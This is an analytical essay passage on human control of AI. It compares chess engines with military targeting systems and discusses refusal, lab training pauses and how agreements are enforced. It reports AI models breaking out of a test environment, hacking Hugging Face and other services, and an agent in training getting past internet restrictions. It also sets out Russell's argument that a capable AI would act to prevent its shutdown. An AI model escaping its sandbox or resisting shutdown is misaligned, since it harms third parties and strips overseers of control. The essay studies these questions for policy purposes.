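People eventually stopped improving chess engines' decisions, which is a problem for the analogy. If war resembles chess in the ways that matter, the same will eventually happen there. If it doesn't, people may remain useful, but chess tournaments can't show that they will. Some military AI may still be at the stage chess engines had reached in 2005, as a defender of the analogy could argue, but that makes the centaur, a team of human and machine, a temporary arrangement. It would also be hard to tell when to end it, because armies fight too few comparable battles to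 test whether human involvement still helps, as chess players could by comparing thousands of games with and without a person choosing the moves.

Phillips-Levine and colleagues rely less on the chess analogy, because they mainly claim that skill with the machine matters more than traditional expertise. Krakowski and colleagues' tournament data support that claim, but they don't show that a skilled user improves on the machine's play. Scharre's argument for a human moral agent doesn't depend on chess, because if people should make some decisions about killing, they should do so even when a machine would win more battles.

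### Minotaurs

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, agree that people and machines will fight in teams but doubt that people will usually lead them. A centaur has a man's head and torso on a horse's body, while a minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body. Sparrow and Henschke use the minotaur to represent people who work under a machine's direction.

Sparrow and Henschke argue that AI has become good at tasks people find hard, such as playing chess and handling huge amounts of data, but robots remain poor at things most people do without thinking. Armies still need soldiers to cross mud, clear buildings and load guns. It is therefore easier to replace the officer who picks the targets than the crew who haul the ammunition. Sparrow and Henschke think people have overlooked this because the best-known military robots fly, and an aircraft has few obstacles to avoid and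 nothing to pick up.

Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Software decides which goods to ship and has them stored where workers can collect them fastest, instead of in fixed places. A handheld device tells each worker what to fetch and where it is. Without the software the workers couldn't find the goods, so they would have trouble taking over even if they had permission. They are almost relays, like Huang in Seoul, though their work takes far more effort than placing stones.

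A military decision-support system can end up in command of soldiers without anyone announcing it. Suppose a soldier's headset marks a distant figure as a threat. This is formally advice, but the system may be drawing on drones and satellites that the soldier can't see, and it has usually been right. Once the system is reliable enough, a soldier who overrules it puts comrades at risk. Sparrow and Henschke expect its advice to acquire "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders".

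They also argue that commanders may have a duty to accept this. Machines that identify and rank targets quickly could prevent troops from firing on their own side and give the enemy less time to shoot. And if a war is just, there are strong ethical reasons to field the force most likely to win it. They consider the Kantian objection that a machine can't respect the people it sends to die and so treats them merely as tools, and the republican objection that people under a machine's power are not free because it can't give them reasons. They think that both objections have some force, but that human commanders also send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes and can't always justify this to them.

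The argument from duty is persuasive for air defence, where everyone wants to prevent friendly fire. It is weaker elsewhere because it is based mostly on saving the lives of friendly forces. A system that protects its own side by shooting earlier may kill more civilians, and a duty to accept its orders would then need a separate justification.

Sparrow and Henschke add that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. A squad that takes orders from an AI is a minotaur, but a human officer may command the AI. Similarly, in Seoul, AlphaGo directed Huang's moves, but its developers had chosen its goal.

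### Scharre's answers

Scharre and Sparrow discussed the paper in *AI* (2023), a U.S. Army War College podcast episode. Scharre readily gave up the claim about chess, saying that teams of people and engines had been the best players for a time, but now "the human just gets in the way." He pointed to what Kasparov calls the shepherd model, in which a person picks the right program for each job and then lets it work alone, much as entrants in the engine tournaments did.

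He would consider handing a task over to machines once they do it better, if only accuracy matters, as may be true of driving. But he also asked whether some tasks should be done only by people, even if machines could do them. He called decisions about the use of force the essence of the military profession, and noted that officers are among the people most reluctant to give such decisions up. His case for the centaur therefore rests mainly on who ought to be responsible, and much less on performance.

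Scharre also doubted that armies would rush to adopt AI commanders, and estimated that AI received about 1 percent of the US defence budget. He expected militaries to like systems that react quickly but to hesitate over one that does "something spooky and weird" and turns out to be right much later, as game-playing programs sometimes do. Sparrow expected faster adoption wherever a system saves its users' lives. His one fixed limit was that nobody should start a war because a machine chose to. He also worried that human generals would lose their skills if machines fought the wars, so an army that later wanted to switch back might have nobody good enough to command it.

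Sparrow is probably right about who will direct many routine tasks, and Scharre is right that this doesn't settle who should make decisions about force. Neither can settle that question by analogy with chess, because a chess team never has to decide whether to kill anyone.

### Where war differs from chess

Speed is the difference between chess and war that most clearly counts against requiring human approval. Chess players know their time limit in advance, whereas in war the enemy largely sets it. A missile flying at Mach 6 covers about two kilometres a second, so one that radar detects 40 kilometres away arrives in about 20 seconds. Human judgment is of little use in those seconds, but it is still very useful earlier, when officers decide where the system may fire and at what. Some combat is also much slower. The CNAS report notes that attackers on foot move so slowly that requiring a person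 to authorise each shot has almost no disadvantage.

People are more useful in war than in chess because the rules of chess are fixed. An engine can play itself millions of times, and any kind of move it meets in a tournament is one it could have met in training. Military simulations still misrepresent weapons, units and terrain, and Sparrow and Henschke think this is why machines don't already direct operations better than people. Human judgment is most valuable in situations that the designers didn't foresee. It adds less in narrow settings, such as a stretch of sea where every submarine belongs to the enemy and a machine only has to recognise a submarine.

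Hidden information can make a human's judgment more or less valuable. Both chess players see the whole board, but a soldier and a machine may each see things that the other can't. The crew over Serbia contributed valuable judgment because they recognised a church that the planners had missed. A soldier who sees only a mark on a headset adds much less, and may even do harm by insisting on approval, like the user in Garber and colleagues' example of the deleted files.

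A chess opponent can adapt only through legal moves, but an enemy in war can jam a system's communications, feed it false data or learn its habits and exploit them. This makes human judgment more valuable, since people can sometimes notice that an order or a set of coordinates makes no sense. Scharre gives the example of a radio message telling a unit to attack friendly forces, which most soldiers would recognize as a trick. But an enemy can also exploit the need for human approval, for instance by launching more rockets at once than anyone could check.

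Chess players can start a new game after a loss, but deaths in war are permanent. In the off-switch game, a larger possible loss made it worth consulting a much worse judge, so irreversible stakes generally make a human veto more valuable, provided that blocking an action is reasonably safe. Suppose an air-defence system proposes 1,000 engagements, one of them against a friendly aircraft. An operator who catches half of such mistakes but wrongly blocks 1 percent of the sound engagements prevents half a shootdown on average and lets about ten missiles through. Her veto is worth having only if shooting down the aircraft is at least about 20 times as bad as letting a missile through. A veto is much easier to justify for a planned strike on a building, where blocking may only delay the strike by a day.

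The analogy with chess fails most completely on goals. A chess engine is designed to win, which is also what its user wants. A commander may have to weigh destroying a radar against sparing a nearby church, or a quick victory against a peace that the other side will accept, and no score can determine how much of one to give up for the other. This makes human judgment more valuable than it is in chess, and its value needn't disappear as machines improve, because it doesn't depend on people being better at finding moves. But this judgment is exercised mostly by the people who set the priorities, and an operator with 20 seconds to approve an interception has almost no opportunity to use it.

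### Weapons and targeting tools in use

Scharre's example of a well-designed human-machine team is C-RAM, a rapid-firing gun system that protects American bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortars. Radars track the incoming rounds, and the system automatically keeps its fire away from friendly aircraft. An operator must authorise each engagement after verifying that the target is a rocket or mortar and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. One operator quoted in the CNAS report said that the human "just presses the button". Article 36 had this kind of role in mind when it argued that human control must involve more than pressing a button.

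Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM is really a minotaur, because its operators are unlikely to contradict the machine. They may be right, but they give no figures for how often operators refuse. Exercises with simulated friendly aircraft in the line of fire would be a better test than such figures.

At least 30 countries have similar defences that can be set to fire without human approval, while a person watches and can stop them. The crews are usually on the same ship or base as the weapon, so they can physically disable it.

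Operators of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, have failed to catch individual errors but still prevented further ones. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, both times with people in the loop. The CNAS report attributes this to "unwarranted trust" in the automation. But the operators then noticed that something was wrong, regained control and halted the system, which prevented a rare fault from causing a long series of shootdowns. Even rare errors add up. If a system met friendly aircraft a million times in a campaign and wrongly attacked once in 10,000 encounters, it would make a hundred wrongful attacks.

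American pilots have also made the opposite mistake. Phillips-Levine and colleagues describe an F-16 system that takes over the controls to stop the aircraft from hitting the ground. Early versions pulled up when they didn't need to, so many pilots switched the system off, and some kept doing so after it had become reliable enough to save lives. In a later programme that pairs pilots with AI agents in aerial combat, one pilot was disabling the agent before it could perform. Individual incidents like these can't show how common either mistake is, but both also occurred in the civilian experiments.

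Phillips-Levine and colleagues suggest retraining such people, and removing them from work with AI if they keep overriding it "without cause". This is reasonable for a pilot who habitually switches off a proven safety device. As a general policy it is risky, because somebody has to decide afterwards what counted as a cause. An analyst who expects to lose her post over unexplained overrides will approve more of the system's recommendations, and her superiors may mistake her approvals for evidence that the system is reliable. The same could happen in Utah's prescription pilot programs.

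The most disputed case is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to find members of armed groups in Gaza. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox, who teach at the US Army War College, write in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the system compared the names of nearly everyone in Gaza with other data to estimate how likely each person was to belong to such a group. If the estimate reached 90 percent, they say, a human analyst reviewed the case for an average of 20 seconds, often checking only that the target was a man.

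The underlying claims, including those about how long the review took and what it involved, come from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists in 2024. The Israeli military disputes them. It says that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists and that its tools only help analysts, who must examine each target independently.

Suppose the account is accurate and the system flagged 1,000 people, each with a 90 percent chance of belonging to an armed group. About 100 of them would not belong to one. An analyst could review all 1,000 in under six hours, but checking that they were men would not remove any male civilians from the list.

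Lack of time is only part of the problem. The crew over Serbia had only 12 seconds after the picture cleared, and used them well. They could see what they were about to hit, they knew why a church mattered, and one of them was holding the controls. An analyst with a name and a score has more time but no comparable evidence, so an extra minute with the same file might change very little.

Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox expect armies to drift towards minotaurs in fast tactical fighting, and accept that this may sometimes be appropriate. They want to keep people in charge of strategy, as "strategic centaurs". Lavender shows that having people choose the policy doesn't guarantee a good one. The people who set the threshold and allowed such short reviews had far more control over who died than the analysts did.

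*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. It argues that militaries most need autonomy in the conditions where AI is most fragile and operators' automation bias is strongest. That is plausible for combat under time pressure or with poor communications. It also implies that a law requiring only a person's involvement would offer the least protection in these especially dangerous conditions.

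### What governments now ask for

States tried to agree on rules for autonomous weapons in November 2026, at the Geneva review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. By midweek, 98 states had supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

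Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes an all-night session. States settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. That phrase describes how states will negotiate and sets no standard for a human operator to meet. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition.

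The same week, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. After returning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). He added that the technology should not be autonomous for major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

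Officials and organizations have also used other phrases for human control. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi had urged at an earlier summit in Washington that AI stay "under human control". In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. American policy refers to appropriate human judgment, a term that Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on autonomous weapons, wants the Department of War (the Pentagon) to define clearly. Huang's role in Seoul is a useful test of these phrases. A military equivalent would be a soldier who enters the coordinates of a target chosen by an AI system and fires, but is not allowed to choose a different one.

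| Wording | Would the relay satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Humans "always be involved" (Bessent, in AsiaOne) | Yes. The soldier takes part in every attack. |
| Not autonomous for major military actions (Bessent, in AsiaOne) | Probably, since nothing happens until the soldier acts. |
| "Under human control" (Xi, in The Business Times) | Unclear. The soldier controls nothing, but a superior who can stop the system might. |
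| Appropriate human judgment (Deveraux) | Not through the soldier, but perhaps through a commander's earlier decisions. |
| Meaningful human control (ICRC) | No, by the standards of Article 36 or Roff and Moyes. |

Bessent's first formula is the weakest. Taken literally, it describes the AI making the decision with a human somehow involved. His other condition covers only "major" actions, and nobody has defined "major". A single strike on a house might not count as major, although a system could recommend thousands of such strikes.

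Deveraux's approach is harder to judge. He argues that policy should describe the human judgment required throughout an engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. This suits fast defensive systems, whose important decisions come early, and it resembles Devitt's advance directives. But it could excuse a human relay at the end of a chain in which each person assumes that somebody else made the judgment. For example, a commander could approve a category of targets in the morning without knowing whom the system would select that night.

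Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) offer a way to distinguish real control from a perfunctory check. They want human control to prevent breaches of the laws of war, support accountability, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that require one. The relay does none of this properly. He can't prevent an unlawful strike if he has no authority to stop it, and blaming him for it would only make him a scapegoat.

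In a 2017 statement to a UN meeting, Scharre said that the term states choose matters less than whether they keep working out what it means. That was reasonable while they were still exploring the subject, but less so now that two governments have, by Bessent's account, endorsed human involvement without saying what the human is for. But the wording Bessent reported would still rule out a launch in which nobody takes part. A soldier would be needed to carry out the order, and could refuse even without authority over the target.

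## Refusing to play, use or run the system

Refusal looks like a form of control that people could keep however strong the system becomes, because it takes no skill at the system's task. A soldier can refuse to fire without being good at picking targets, and a chess player can decline to play an engine without being good at chess. They only have to accept the consequences. Someone who has to approve the system's choices, by contrast, must recognize the bad ones, which gets harder as the system improves.

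### A game you can leave

A chess engine has very little power over anyone who won't play it. Stockfish can beat any human, but only after someone starts a game, and it can do nothing to a person who closes the window. People who lose to it can take back twenty moves and try different ones, or have a second copy of the engine play for them. People with a goal other than winning, such as capturing a few pawns, can often achieve it even if they lose.

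A big enough head start can also make up for a lack of skill. In chess, this is called playing at odds, and the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. One amateur, who put his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish 14's at 3549, posted the results of such games online. Under the rating formula, he would be expected to score less than one point in a million games on equal terms. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten and lost the other by blundering his own queen. He traded pieces whenever he could, since an extra queen matters more when fewer pieces remain.

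He found smaller odds much harder. Without its two bishops, Stockfish still won about half the games. Without a rook, it beat him roughly twenty times in a row before he got a draw. Players usually count a rook as only one pawn less than two bishops, but a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. By then the engine had won back most of what it was missing.

The result depended heavily on the choice of engine, so it is weak evidence that people with enough resources can hold off a much more intelligent opponent. Stockfish's search assumes the best reply to every trap, so it seldom sets the kind an amateur would fall into. Volunteers have since trained versions of Leela to play people at odds, and most players now need more than an extra queen to break even. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) cites a survey of blitz games on the website Lichess.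 To break even at queen odds, a player needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 when Leela had White and 2607 when it had Black, whereas the amateur's rating was 1200.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an even harder test, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games against strong titled players. The organiser then allowed an extra second per move, and titled players played more than 400 games at that pace. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead. He beat Leela by 20 points to 14 and won $300.

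These figures probably overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games at many different odds, suggests that people stop or choose harder odds once they start winning, and that they copy the program's fast pace when they should be thinking. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that extra time benefits the weaker player much more than the side giving odds, so longer games would help the human players. Even so, an extra queen was more than enough against one superhuman engine and far too little against another, and their ordinary ratings would not have predicted this difference.

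Knowing an engine's weaknesses isn't a reliable defence either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a locked position in which White has extra rooks that can't reach anything to attack. A person quickly sees that it is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White. Stockfish still beats everyone, presumably because its opponents can rarely steer a game into such a position.

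### When leaving is not enough

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that people facing a superintelligent AI can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. In a newspaper article, Russell (2019) compares the idea of switching it off to the claim that we can always "just play better moves" than a superhuman chess program. Both pieces of advice describe success but include no way to achieve it.

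His reason is that a system that is off can't achieve whatever goal its designers gave it. A superintelligent system would therefore have thought of the switch already and taken steps to prevent its use, even if it had no desire to live.

The argument that an AI system would resist being switched off is convincing only for a system that can reason about the switch and act on that reasoning. Stockfish's designers limited its search to legal chess moves, so anyone can stop it by pulling the plug, and making it stronger at chess wouldn't change this. An agent that can write software and use the internet can do much more, and may be able to plan for its owner's attempt to stop it. Chess engines are therefore a poor guide to whether people could stop such an agent, whichever side cites them.

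Leaving also protects people only if the system doesn't reach them elsewhere. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in the test, so it had nothing to refuse. Only OpenAI could have declined to run those models. The people with the most reason to refuse a system may often be unable to stop it by refusing.

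### Players and tournaments

A player who refuses to face a program in a tournament can lose the game by default. In May 2000 the Dutch chess federation let the program Fritz SSS* into its national championship with eleven human players. *Dutch Championship with Fritz* (Friedel, 2000) reports that Fritz could win the title but no money, and that a human who tied with it for first would be champion. The grandmaster Paul van der Sterren refused to play it and scored zero by default. Manuel Bosboom played but resigned after four moves, according to *Fritz zorgt voor opwinding bij Nederlands kampioenschap* (Max Euwe Centrum, 2020).

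Van der Sterren was rated 2526 and Fritz an estimated 2640, so Van der Sterren could have expected about 0.34 points from the game. Bosboom, rated 2461, could have expected about 0.26. In the final standings in *Dutch Championship Tournament*, Van der Sterren has 7 points, level with Fritz and Sergei Tiviakov, while Jeroen Piket has 7½ and the winner, Loek van Wely, has 8½. Beating Fritz would have given Van der Sterren second place but not the title. When someone asked what he would have done if the title had depended on the game, he replied, "Precisely in that case, I wouldn't have played."

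He never played Fritz, but his refusal didn't keep the program out of the tournament. It helped Fritz in the standings, because a player who refuses alone gives a point to the opponent he objects to. Based on the ratings, Fritz's expected score against the two protesters was about 1.4 points, and it got 2. It finished in a tie for third with 7 points out of 11, so the extra 0.6 points may well have made the difference. The protests did draw attention, and the championship made the front page of a national newspaper.

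American rules dealt with this by moving the choice to tournament entry. US Chess (2020) allowed computers only in tournaments that had advertised them, and players who entered such a tournament could not object to being paired with one. A note to directors treated entry as implied consent and suggested giving players a chance to withdraw. Anyone unwilling to play a computer then had to give up the whole event rather than one game, but no computer got a point without playing. Computers could win only prizes reserved for them. FIDE's *Playing Rules for Computers* restricts prizes in the same way and requires the operator to obey each of the computer's instructions.

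Tournaments have been much more successful than players at refusing computers. In *No Computers Allowed (TLA)*, a discussion on the US Chess forum, one contributor wrote that the last rated American game between a computer and a person was apparently in June 1995. Others explained that excluding computers had become the default. One predicted that if a program like AlphaZero were entered, many of the other entrants would withdraw, which could cost the organiser thousands of dollars. US Chess' *Official Rules of Chess* (2025) records that the federation deleted its whole section on computer entrants in 2024.

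This refusal has lasted for decades with almost no downside, but it was easy to maintain because developers had stopped trying to enter human tournaments. Contributors to the forum pointed out that developers once needed these tournaments to measure their programs' strength. They can now test a program against other engines and would learn little from playing humans.

### Developers and governments

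IBM retired Deep Blue after the 1997 match and didn't give Kasparov the rematch he wanted. DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competition in May 2017, at the end of the event in Wuzhen. In *AlphaGo's next move*, Hassabis and Silver (2017) called that week the highest possible pinnacle for the program and said the team would move on to other scientific problems. DeepMind gave up little by withdrawing AlphaGo, since it had no one left to beat.

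AlphaGo itself stayed retired, but the retirement didn't extend to similar programs, and DeepMind never meant it to. Hassabis and Silver promised another paper on their methods and hoped that other developers would use it to build their own strong Go programs. In chess, volunteers soon rebuilt DeepMind's later program, AlphaZero, as Leela, and the review *Leela Chess Zero* is subtitled "AlphaZero for the PC". Others can still build similar programs after a developer retires its own, especially if the developer has published its methods.

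OpenAI had stronger reasons to stop in 2026, and more to lose. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training for two weeks. In August it announced that its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were still on hold, while smaller ones continued. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI also introduced new monitoring, and that its rival Anthropic saw no need to pause. With a fixed number of chips, a 20 percent overhead leaves about 83 percent of them for the work itself.

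The second pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. The company stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It would resume only after confirming it had closed the gap and testing the system further. The pause ended on October 1. Later that month, OpenAI said its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

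These pauses are some evidence against applying Russell's argument to current systems. The run stopped when people at OpenAI decided to stop it, but by then the agent had already reached the internet, and the company had learned in July what its models could do there. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, which is quick for a company but slow for a program. Someone also has to notice a problem before giving the order, so this refusal still depends on the sort of monitoring that reviewers elsewhere do rather badly.

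The pause lasted as long as OpenAI had said it would because the company set conditions it could meet and then met them. A promise to stop indefinitely would have been harder to keep. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) relays the company's view that the pause hurt its competitive position and that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. Days before the second pause, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult to reach.

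A government can force an unwilling developer to withdraw a system. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the US Commerce Department had used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1, after 19 days. The order was effective while in force, though Anthropic and its customers presumably bore most of the burden. It didn't require Anthropic's rivals to withdraw their models. Governments have even less success at binding one another, as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons showed.

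### Two rivals and an adviser

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each decide whether to use an AI adviser, as in Altman's problem. The numbers measure how well each rival does, with A's result first.

| | B refrains | B uses the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A uses the adviser** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains from using the adviser, A gets 4 by using it and 3 by refraining. If B uses it, A gets 2 by using it and 1 by refraining. A therefore gains 1 by using it whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both use it and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both refrained. Neither has to be greedy or reckless for this to happen, because A is better off using an adviser even if A sincerely wants nobody to use one.

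Now suppose that a referee catches a user with probability d and imposes a penalty P. Using the adviser gains 1 and costs d × P on average, so refraining is better when

d × P > 1

A penalty of 5 is enough to deter use if the referee catches more than one user in five, and a penalty of 20 is enough if the referee catches more than one in twenty. Weaker enforcement can leave both rivals worse off than having no referee. If the expected penalty, d × P, is 0.8, both still use the adviser and average 1.2 each after penalties, compared with 2 without a referee.

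Mistaken convictions weaken the deterrent too. If the referee also punishes an innocent player with probability f, that player has less to lose by cheating, and the condition becomes

(d − f) × P > 1

With a penalty of 20, catching 6 percent of users is enough to deter use of the adviser if the referee never convicts an innocent player, since the expected penalty is 0.06 × 20 = 1.2. If the referee also convicts 2 percent of innocent players, using the adviser raises the expected penalty by only (0.06 − 0.02) × 20 = 0.8, and players again do better by using it.

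Rivals who meet repeatedly may not need a referee. Suppose each refrains from using the adviser until the other uses it, and then uses it in every later round. A player who breaks the agreement gains 1 in the first round but loses 1 in each later round, because both players then get 2 instead of 3. Refraining is better for anyone who expects more than one further round. But this works only if the rival notices the cheating. If it goes unnoticed for five rounds, the cheater gains 5, so refraining is better only for a player who expects more than five rounds after that.

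The example leaves out people like Van der Sterren, who would not have played Fritz even to win a title. Someone who values doing without the adviser at more than 1 will not use it, even with no referee and no second round. Many chess players probably feel this way about their own games, which is one reason to be careful about crediting enforcement for all the honesty in chess.

### How chess keeps engines out

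Chess is a good test of this example because a player can now use a phone as the adviser. Federations ban players from using engines during ordinary games, and US Chess's 2020 rules set the same penalties for consulting a computer as for asking another person. The online rules are broader, and Internet Chess Club's *Help & Rules of Play* bans engines, databases, books, notes and any other external assistance.

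Officials look for cheating by watching the player or examining the moves. At a tournament, they may search for phones and check who keeps leaving the room. Players at home are harder to watch. For an online championship, US Chess (2020) required each player to keep two webcams connected throughout, one of them pointed at the player's face. To examine the moves, officials compare them with an engine's choices and ask whether someone of that rating would find so many of the engine's moves unaided. Matches in easy positions are weak evidence, because any player would find an obvious move such as recapturing a queen.

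When most players are honest, examining moves can flag almost as many honest players as cheats. Suppose 100 of 10,000 players cheat, and a test flags 60 percent of the cheats and 0.5 percent of the others. It flags 60 cheats and about 50 honest players, so a flag alone is wrong almost half the time. A stricter test might flag 20 cheats and only one honest player. That is a much fairer basis for punishment, but d falls to 0.2, so the penalty has to be more than five times what a cheat stands to gain to deter cheating.

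A patient cheat can also make his moves look normal. Poulidis and colleagues found that experts get most of the benefit of an engine's move from a warning that the moment is critical. An accomplice could give that warning by coughing twice a game. The player would then find the moves himself, and comparing them with an engine's would show little except that he had played well.

Nobody knows how common this is. The number of players caught leaves out everyone who got away with it, and it can rise because more players cheat or because officials look harder. The $300 challenge against Leela provides a little evidence, as its organiser suspected none of the participants of using an engine. They were titled players who had revealed their names, so each would have risked a career for $300 by cheating. An anonymous teenager online has much less to lose, and d × P may well be below 1 in that case.

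Chess has also had to protect players from mistaken accusations. In July 2026, FIDE suspended the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik for publicly alleging cheating without adequate evidence. *FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission issues a decision* (ChessBase, 2026) gives the sanction as a two-year ban, with the second year suspended, and 12 months of unpaid service to chess. Kramnik said he would appeal. *Chess federation suspends former world champion* (Brown, 2026) reports that one of the accused, the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, had denied cheating and said before his death in 2025 that if he started doing well, "people assume the worst of intentions". Public suspicion penalizes honest players, especially those who play unusually well.

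Despite all this, the ban largely survives in over-the-board chess. The best evidence that detection matters comes from correspondence chess, which uses the same pieces and moves. No arbiter can watch someone at home for months, so the ICCF's players can't be monitored that way, and the ICCF lets them use engines. Almost everyone draws, which corresponds to the box in the example where both rivals use the adviser and neither gains on the other. The ICCF might not have banned engines even if it could have enforced a ban, but it is hard to see how any ban could have worked.

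Other things help besides detection. Organisers control who enters, and a federation can expel a cheat and adjust the opponents' scores, as US Chess rules now provide. The game leaves a complete record that officials can examine again years later with a better engine. Nobody outside the game is worse off when human players miss good moves. Spectators want to see what people can do, so they value an unassisted game more even though the moves are worse. If they want the best possible chess, they can watch two engines play at any time.

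### Which other uses resemble chess?

That last advantage is missing almost everywhere else. A patient wants the right diagnosis and doesn't much care whether the doctor found it unaided. If an adviser improves the results, two hospitals that both use it should end up better off than two that both refrain, so the numbers in the table don't apply to them and they have no reason to refuse together. The example applies where the adviser mainly helps one rival against the other, or where using it harms everyone, as some people think the race to build more capable AI does.

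Competing AI labs fit the table better than hospitals do, but they have few of the means that chess has to enforce its ban. The comparison below assumes the labs have agreed to pause some kind of training.

| Condition | Chess at the board | Correspondence chess | A pause agreed by AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others see a breach? | Often, by watching the player and examining the moves | Hardly ever | Only in part, since training happens in private |
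| Who can punish it? | The arbiter and the federation | The federation, if it could prove anything | A government, within its own borders |
| What does a cheat gain? | Rating points and prizes | The same | Possibly a lasting lead |
| Do outsiders lose from restraint? | No | No | Yes, if useful products arrive later |

The third row may be the most troublesome. A chess player who cheats in one round starts the next with the same pieces as everyone else, but a lab that trains through a pause keeps what it has built, and its advantage grows if the resulting model speeds up its research. The gain from cheating is then much larger than 1, and the penalty has to grow with it. Retaliation in later rounds is also less of a threat, because the lab may be too far ahead by then to care.

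OpenAI's proposal for shared rules addresses detection most directly. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing agreed thresholds of capability. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time on a measure that reflects how well a model predicts text, and it wants labs to use that measure alongside others. Rivals could then at least compare scores. But each lab would be reporting on models that nobody outside it had seen, so it would be checking its own compliance. The proposal also leaves the first threshold undecided.

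A government could act as the referee within its own borders. The order to Anthropic showed that the United States can quickly take a model out of use. It could presumably do the same to a lab that broke an agreed pause, if it knew about the breach. Between countries there is no equivalent of FIDE, and a state that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong reason to keep its own program running. Van der Sterren knew that staying away from the board in Rotterdam would give Fritz only one point, but a state that stops its program can't know how much it would concede.
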